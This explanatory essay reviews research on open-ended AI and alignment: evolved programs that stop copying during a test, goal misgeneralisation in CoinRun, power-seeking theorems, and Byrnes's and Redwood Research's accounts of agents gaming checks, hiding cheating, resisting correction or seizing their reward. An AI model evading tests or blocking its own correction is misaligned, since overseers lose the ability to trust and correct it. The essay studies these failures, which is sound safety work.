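In 1990, Tom Ray developed Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that shared one computer memory. Tierra did not score the programs, but it removed the oldest ones and those that caused the most errors. Programs sometimes copied themselves imperfectly, which introduced variation. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the system, but a complex ecology appeared the first time it ran without crashing. Some programs lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead, which made them shorter and quicker to copy. Other programs then took processor time from these parasites.

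Ray had hoped for an interesting tree of life, so he considered the parasites a success, though someone who wanted self-sufficient programs would have called them cheats. Even without a stated goal, the programs were under pressure to leave copies, but nothing in the system defined failure.

**Playing dead.** Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, without letting them become faster at copying. He made the system pause after every mutation and measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

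Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves during the test. He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, but this only partly helped. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs began to perform those tasks only some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent in the normal environment.

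Some mutants stayed slow during the test by chance, without any planning. They survived it, and their descendants spread. This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's removal of the markers that its check relied on, although that system had a score to raise and Ofria's programs had only a survival rule.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found movements that struck the box in a way that forced the fingers open, so that they gripped it firmly. The search for variety had got around the restriction.

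The search for gaits for the six-legged robot produced a similar surprise. One cell of its grid was for walking without any foot touching the ground, which the researchers thought was impossible. The search filled that cell with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

The organisers chose these stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they show what can happen but not how often. Many of the other stories involve an ordinary score. Researchers could usually fix the problem once somebody noticed it.

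### Was it good that people diverged from evolution?

Ecoffet and colleagues don't think the gap between incentives and results is purely bad. They analyse biological evolution as if someone had intended it to produce beneficial general intelligence. The people it produced no longer act only to survive and reproduce. They use birth control, and they question their own desires using reason, which presumably spread because it helped their ancestors survive.

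Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth depends on this divergence. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would get rid of creativity, love and justice wherever they were inefficient.

The argument conflicts with a common worry in AI safety, that a very capable system might pursue a trivial goal to the end. The standard example is a machine that turns the planet's resources into paperclips, even though it can understand that paperclips don't matter much. The worry rests on the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that any level of ability can go with more or less any goal. If agents could outgrow the incentives that shaped them, as people partly have, a bad incentive might do less lasting harm.

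For a designer, though, the same example is more of a warning. Anyone who builds an AI system is in evolution's position, and people now routinely act against what evolution selected for. They call the outcome good, but they judge it by the values they ended up with. An agent that drifted towards quite different values might approve of those just as firmly. Ecoffet and colleagues add that such agents would be more likely to reach human moral judgements if moral claims can be objectively true, but philosophers disagree about whether they can.

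### Does novelty make a system unsafe?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They start from the novelty half of Hughes and colleagues' definition, which requires later artifacts to be harder to predict. If this means that the observer gave them a lower probability, an open-ended system is unpredictable by definition. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries, one of which might be the recipe for a dangerous virus. Nobody could tell at the start which discoveries would come later or whether they would be safe.

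The definition alone doesn't establish that a system that is hard to predict is unsafe. It requires the probabilities to keep falling, but they could fall from 60% towards 50% and never go below it. More importantly, an observer who can't predict an artifact may still be sure of some property it will have. For example, AlphaGo's moves surprised professional Go players, but they knew the program could only place stones on a board.

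The step is much stronger when some possible outputs are dangerous and nobody can tell in advance which ones, as in the virus example. The step also depends on what "safe" means. Sheth and colleagues define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks. On that definition, a system whose risks nobody can assess is unsafe even if it never harms anyone. That is a reasonable standard for an aircraft, but failing to meet it doesn't show that harm is likely.

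Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, then forking it into several copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. If the copies produced very different robots but none ever damaged its surroundings, the behaviour that matters would be predictable even though the robots' designs were not.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that safety guarantees do not last, because an open-ended system keeps changing after it is tested. Parts that are safe separately may also behave badly together.

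Third, Sheth and colleagues claim that safety, speed and novelty trade off, so a system can have at most two of them in full. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs half an hour to check a familiar design but four hours to check a new kind. The reviewer can check 16 familiar designs a day or two new ones. A system that produces 16 new kinds a day must slow down, become less original or leave 14 unchecked, but a second reviewer or a better checking tool would ease the limit. Sheth and colleagues give examples of the trade-off, such as drug discovery and computer games, but no proof or measurement.

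The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a later version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, for its July 2026 meeting. The new title is more forceful about timing. According to *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from one author's institute, ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the paper warns that small errors could compound and that existing safety methods often assume stable objectives.

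The 2025 version acknowledges two objections. The first is that current systems are too weak to do much harm, so strict limits would only hold back research. This is persuasive for a walker on an obstacle course, but less so for a system that designs molecules. The second is that open-ended systems are uncontrollable anyway, so safeguards are futile. If that were true, it would be a better reason not to run them than to run them without safeguards.

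### Understanding as part of the aim

Hughes and colleagues connect safety and open-endedness through learnability, the other half of their definition. If a system's products become too complex for people to learn from, the system stops being open-ended for people. A designer who wants an open-ended system therefore already has a reason to keep it understandable. AlphaGo met this standard, since people who studied its play improved their results against it.

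This is a good reason to build systems that explain themselves, but it offers little protection if they don't. Once people can no longer learn from a system's output, the system no longer meets the definition of open-ended, but it keeps running with the same abilities. Hughes and colleagues note that a superhuman system with a larger memory might still be able to learn from its own output after people no longer could.

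Learnability also covers only what the observer chooses to predict. An engineer who learns to predict the shape of each new aircraft may learn nothing about whether its fuel tank leaks. And people can fully understand some dangerous things, such as a recipe for a poison.

Hughes and colleagues accept that people need to guide an open-ended system as well as understand it. Nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Without guidance, it might end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. Hughes and colleagues want it to alert people to unexpected and possibly important results instead of waiting for someone to find them.

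### Has anyone tested ways to steer?

One proposal is to let people choose which products the search builds on. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which human choices made novelty search more efficient, but it is an open question whether such choices also make the products safer. Evidence from animals is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecology without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Human selection is also slow and expensive. A model of human preferences could replace most of the human choices, but it would be another proxy.

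Another proposal is to keep the search out of forbidden regions. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simple benchmark: find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, tested something close to this with a six-legged robot. The robot uses a learned forward model to predict where each new gait would take it, and tries only gaits that it expects to end somewhere safe. If it enters a forbidden area anyway, it uses gaits it already knows to get out. Its safety score is:

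safety = (distance to danger − margin) / (greatest distance so far − margin)

With a margin of 0.2 metres and a greatest distance of 2.2 metres, a robot 1.2 metres from danger scores 0.5. Under one rule that Lim and colleagues tested, a robot with score s may try a gait only if the predicted new score is above s(1 − s). At 0.5 the new score must exceed 0.25, so the robot can move fairly freely. At 0.1 it must exceed 0.09, so the robot can hardly go any closer to the danger. They report that the robot learned a full repertoire of gaits without anyone having to reset it.

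In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) used MAP-Elites to plan movements for two simulated pendulums, and discarded plans that a learned model predicted would be unsafe. In one task, the agent earned more reward the higher it swung the tip, but the top quarter of the range was forbidden. They report high rewards with few violations. However, the method can't screen its first episode, because it takes random actions then to collect data for its first model.

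These experiments show that a search for variety can stay within a boundary reasonably well if someone defines the boundary first, as the researchers did with a map of the obstacles or a formula for the forbidden zone. Nobody could map every dangerous discovery a scientific system might make. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how far each new product can differ from known ones, which wouldn't require a complete map but would reduce novelty.

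The third proposal, repeated evaluation, has the most direct evidence. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the Absolute Zero method, in which a model invents its own programming puzzles, and tested their responses to harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses trended clearly downward over 200 steps.

They also let a coding agent with a 480-billion-parameter model build a memory of strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

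These results support the claim that guarantees stop holding over time, although the agents worked on coding tasks and may not be open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense. They also show that regular tests can detect a decline. But Shao and colleagues did not use the test results to choose which version of an agent to keep. If a developer did, the test would become a selection pressure, as it did for Ofria's programs, some of which still got past his test after he randomised its inputs.

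## What goals do agents trained this way end up with?

Even a perfect training signal would not determine which goal an agent learns, because several goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training. For example, the robot vacuum that learned to seek dark carpet received as much reward in training as one that sought dirt would have. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

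### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple platform game, to demonstrate the problem. The player starts on the left and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

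The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, this one scored badly on it.

The failure is easy to miss because an agent that ignores the coin often bumps into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a rerun in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

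Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in three other games:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with shapes | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

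In the last game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so looking for keys was a good strategy. The agent kept looking for them even when half the keys were useless.

It can be hard to say exactly what goal such an agent has learned. In the CoinRun agent, the *actor*, which chose moves, and the *critic*, which predicted future reward, learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far.

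Ordinary variety did not prevent any of this. The rerun used 100,000 generated levels, but they all had the coin at the right-hand end. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. An endless supply of levels therefore helps only if the levels vary in the relevant feature, which here was the position of the coin or cheese.

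### Finding the levels that matter

A designer who doesn't know which coincidence to break can't add the right 2% of levels by hand. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes using an adversary to find these levels by maximising regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's actual return.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner averages about 0.99 points. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can produce this mouse. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of mazes after training, the mouse loses about 0.9 points per maze on average. The paper proves more generally that a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal when the share of training levels that reveal the wrong goal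 is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

An adversary that maximises regret would offer this mouse only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse would lose a full point in each. The same tolerance of 0.01 then rules this mouse out. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return after any change in the mix of levels. The main proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, that the adversary can offer any level, and that the reward is right in all of them.

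The paper tested this in three grid worlds, where revealing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the supply of training levels. Training on random levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two worlds and 1% in the third. In the world with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that, because the adversary replayed revealing levels much more often than they occurred in the supply. The strongest version of ACCEL, the method that edits promising levels, solved each level to calculate the best achievable return exactly. It worked in every world at every share above zero.

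PLR failed because it can only replay levels it has already encountered. ACCEL failed in the main experiments because its edits never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. With edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented the problem even when the original supply contained no revealing levels.

The other failure came from estimating regret. In the keys-and-chests world, a practical version of ACCEL used the highest return the agent had achieved so far as its estimate of the best achievable return. The levels that could have revealed the agent's mistake had few chests, so the agent rarely did well on them by chance, and the estimate stayed too low to expose the mistake. This version did worse than training on random levels.

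The remedy also needs a true goal to measure regret against, which many open-ended methods lack. If an agent is rewarded for surprise, minimising regret would at best make it seek surprise reliably, whether or not that is a good goal.

### Would a curious machine preserve humanity?

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, thinks curiosity would be one of the safest goals to give a powerful AI. Fortune (2023) quotes his original argument that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He added that the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined are probably not as interesting as humanity.

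Musk made the case again in an October 2026 interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he wants AI to pursue truth and be deeply curious about everything in the universe. He thinks such an AI would see human civilisation as a valuable product of evolution and so have its own reason to preserve it. He doesn't expect people to stay in control, and compares their future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people mostly watch from a distance.

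The blogger Scott Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm them. A curious AI might learn more by running harmful experiments on people, or by simulating them, than by leaving them alone. Once it knew what flourishing people were like, it might move on to something else. Alexander also doubts that developers could reliably make curiosity an AI's goal.

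The usual formulas for curiosity support the point about moving on. Under a visit-count bonus, for example, the ten-thousandth look at something earns a hundredth of the reward for the first. Musk could reply that people keep inventing new things, and that a civilisation may be the best example of an open-ended system. That is a good reason for a curious machine to prefer people to bare rock, but it doesn't show that the machine would prefer people to anything else it might make from the same resources, such as a society of other machines. Even an AI that kept people around might not treat them well, because wars and epidemics can be interesting too.

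### Keeping options open

A drive for empowerment poses a more direct problem because it resembles a drive for power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most possible goals.

Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to a single final state, or right, where it can choose among three. If its goal assigns each final state a random value between 0 and 1, the best one is on the right three times out of four. So if the state on the left is being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals. Langosco and colleagues cite this work as a reason to worry about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal.

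An agent that values empowerment would also go right, even if it had no other goal. Going right keeps three final states reachable, which gives the agent log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of empowerment, while going left gives it none. The agent might also be reluctant to choose a final state, because choosing one gives up the other two.

Turner's theorems concern the best policies for a wide range of goals. They don't show which goals training produces, or that a trained agent will find the best policy. Researchers have mostly tested empowerment over short periods in small worlds, where an agent has little power to gain.

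Some researchers propose rewarding an AI for people's empowerment instead of its own. Yuqing Du and colleagues tried this in *AvE* (2020), with an assistant that didn't need to infer where people wanted to go in order to help them land a simulated spacecraft. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk suggested a much larger version in a December interview, in which an AI's goal could be to maximise the total freedom of action of all humanity.

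An AI rewarded for people's total empowerment could help them without knowing what they want, and would lose reward by imprisoning or killing them. But maximising the total could leave some people with no freedom. If two people each have 16 options, their combined empowerment is 4 + 4 = 8 bits. If one has 1,024 options and the other only one, it is 10 + 0 = 10 bits, so the AI would prefer the second arrangement. A designer could fix this by counting only the person with the fewest options. It would still be hard to handle the many cases where people want fewer options, such as getting married or giving money away, and an AI that protected their freedom too strictly might try to stop them.

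### Can feedback correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton argue that a bad reward can be corrected if the user's feedback can keep adjusting the mix of measurements behind it, so they don't rely on finding one good drive. If an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

Silver and Sutton's best argument is that people already manage each other this way. An employer who sees staff gaming a target changes the target, and nobody expects the first version to be perfect. An agent that keeps learning could also notice that it is causing distress and change its behaviour, which a fixed system can't do. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They accept that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, that agents which don't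 think in human terms may be harder to understand, and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that agents like these may become extremely capable, but thinks the plan would make them callous. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. If the user's approval is part of the reward, the agent could earn more by threatening or manipulating the user. Byrnes argues that letting feedback choose among a hundred-dimensional range of rewards doesn't help if every reward in the range is dangerous.

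He grants that developers can fix such problems today by switching an agent off, changing the reward and trying again, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Suppose the paint shaker earns 10 points a day and honest coaching earns 1. If the user notices after three days and corrects the reward, the agent earns 3 × 10 + 362 × 1 = 392 points in a year. If it can hide the trick or prevent the correction, it earns 3,650, so it can prefer this plan without any ill will towards the user.

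Goal misgeneralisation makes correction harder still. An agent of this kind judges a new plan by its learned estimate of future reward, and the true reward can correct that estimate only after the agent has acted. That is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward. Byrnes compares such an agent to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people with addictions also take medicines that block the reward. An agent might likewise avoid or block a reward, so the designer can't be sure that the reward will correct the agent's goals.

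Byrnes also thinks people are wrong to judge these agents by the examples of humans and today's language models. Most humans have innate drives that make them care about others, and language models pick up much of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learns only from its own rewards can observe kindness and learn what it achieves without acquiring any wish to be kind. Ineffable Intelligence's plan to train without human data is close to the case he has in mind. His later post *Foom & Doom 2* adds that developers write these reward functions in code, where concepts such as kindness are hard to specify.

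Both sides expect the first reward to be wrong, but they disagree about whether a highly capable agent would leave people able to correct it. Silver and Sutton treat a user's distress as information that improves the agent's goal, whereas Byrnes expects the agent to plan around the correction as it would any other obstacle.

Byrnes offers examples and a challenge to propose something better, which don't prove that every possible reward would fail. He thinks a solution probably exists, perhaps one modelled on human compassion. But his objection identifies a real gap, since nothing in the plan would make an agent want to be corrected. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research. Trial and error may be good enough for today's agents, as Byrnes agrees, but evidence from them can't settle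 what happens when an agent is capable enough to interfere.

### Models that seek reward or selection

An agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Moving the coin in CoinRun can reveal that an agent has learned to run right, but not that it has learned to pursue whatever earns points. A points-seeking agent would go to the coin every time, so its regret would be zero and training with a regret-maximising adversary would not correct it. Its behaviour would differ from that of a coin-seeking agent only when it found a way to get the points without the coin.

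Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* groups this motive with similar ones. A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward in the current episode. Other models might want training to reinforce each of their actions, or want developers to deploy them, whatever reward they get. The essay calls all of these models *fitness-seekers*, because each wants some form of success under the process that selects AI behaviour. Such goals are plausible because they are simple and fit almost any training task.

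As evidence, Redwood Research points to models that write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data or play down problems in their work. The essay calls this behaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like fitness-seeking. The behaviour doesn't establish what goals the models have, because a model could cheat out of habit, without any idea of reward, and careless work on hard-to-check tasks could simply reflect a lack of useful training. The experiments in which learned cheating spread to sabotage also show that a model trained on faulty rewards can acquire motives other than getting more reward.

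A pure reward-seeker would be safer in some ways than an AI with a long-term plan to take control. The reward would usually take few resources to provide, so developers could often give it what it seeks. Different copies would have little reason to work together, since each would seek reward only in its own episode. It would also tend to misbehave early enough for people to notice, because it would gain nothing by waiting.

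The essay describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could still contribute to disaster:

- **Work that only looks good.** A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check. Safety research is harder to check than research on making AI more capable, so it could suffer more.
- **Changing motives.** One copy might develop a long-term goal during use and pass it on to others through shared notes or memory.
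- **Manipulation.** Anyone who can credibly promise a reward might be able to buy the AI's help, including another AI.
- **Taking control.** A sufficiently capable AI might find that seizing control of its reward is more reliable than trusting people to keep supplying it.

The first is the most immediate. It is another case of Goodhart's law, in which the AI itself aims at the measure. The last depends on abilities that current models don't have, and the essay describes its whole analysis as speculative.

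Changing motives are a particular concern for agents that never stop learning. A developer might test such an agent early and find only a harmless interest in reward, but that result may not hold months later. In Redwood Research's example, an AI that has only sought reward discovers that nobody is rewarding it any more. It could carry on as if it were still in training, fall back on some other drive or start to reconsider what it wants. Its training would give developers little basis for predicting which of these it would do.

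Correcting the agent each time it misbehaves could make this worse. Repeatedly training against the cheating developers can see may favour models that cheat less, but it may also favour models that aim to stay deployed and therefore hide their cheating. This gives some support to Byrnes's doubts about trial and error, although nobody has yet shown how often such training produces the second kind of model.
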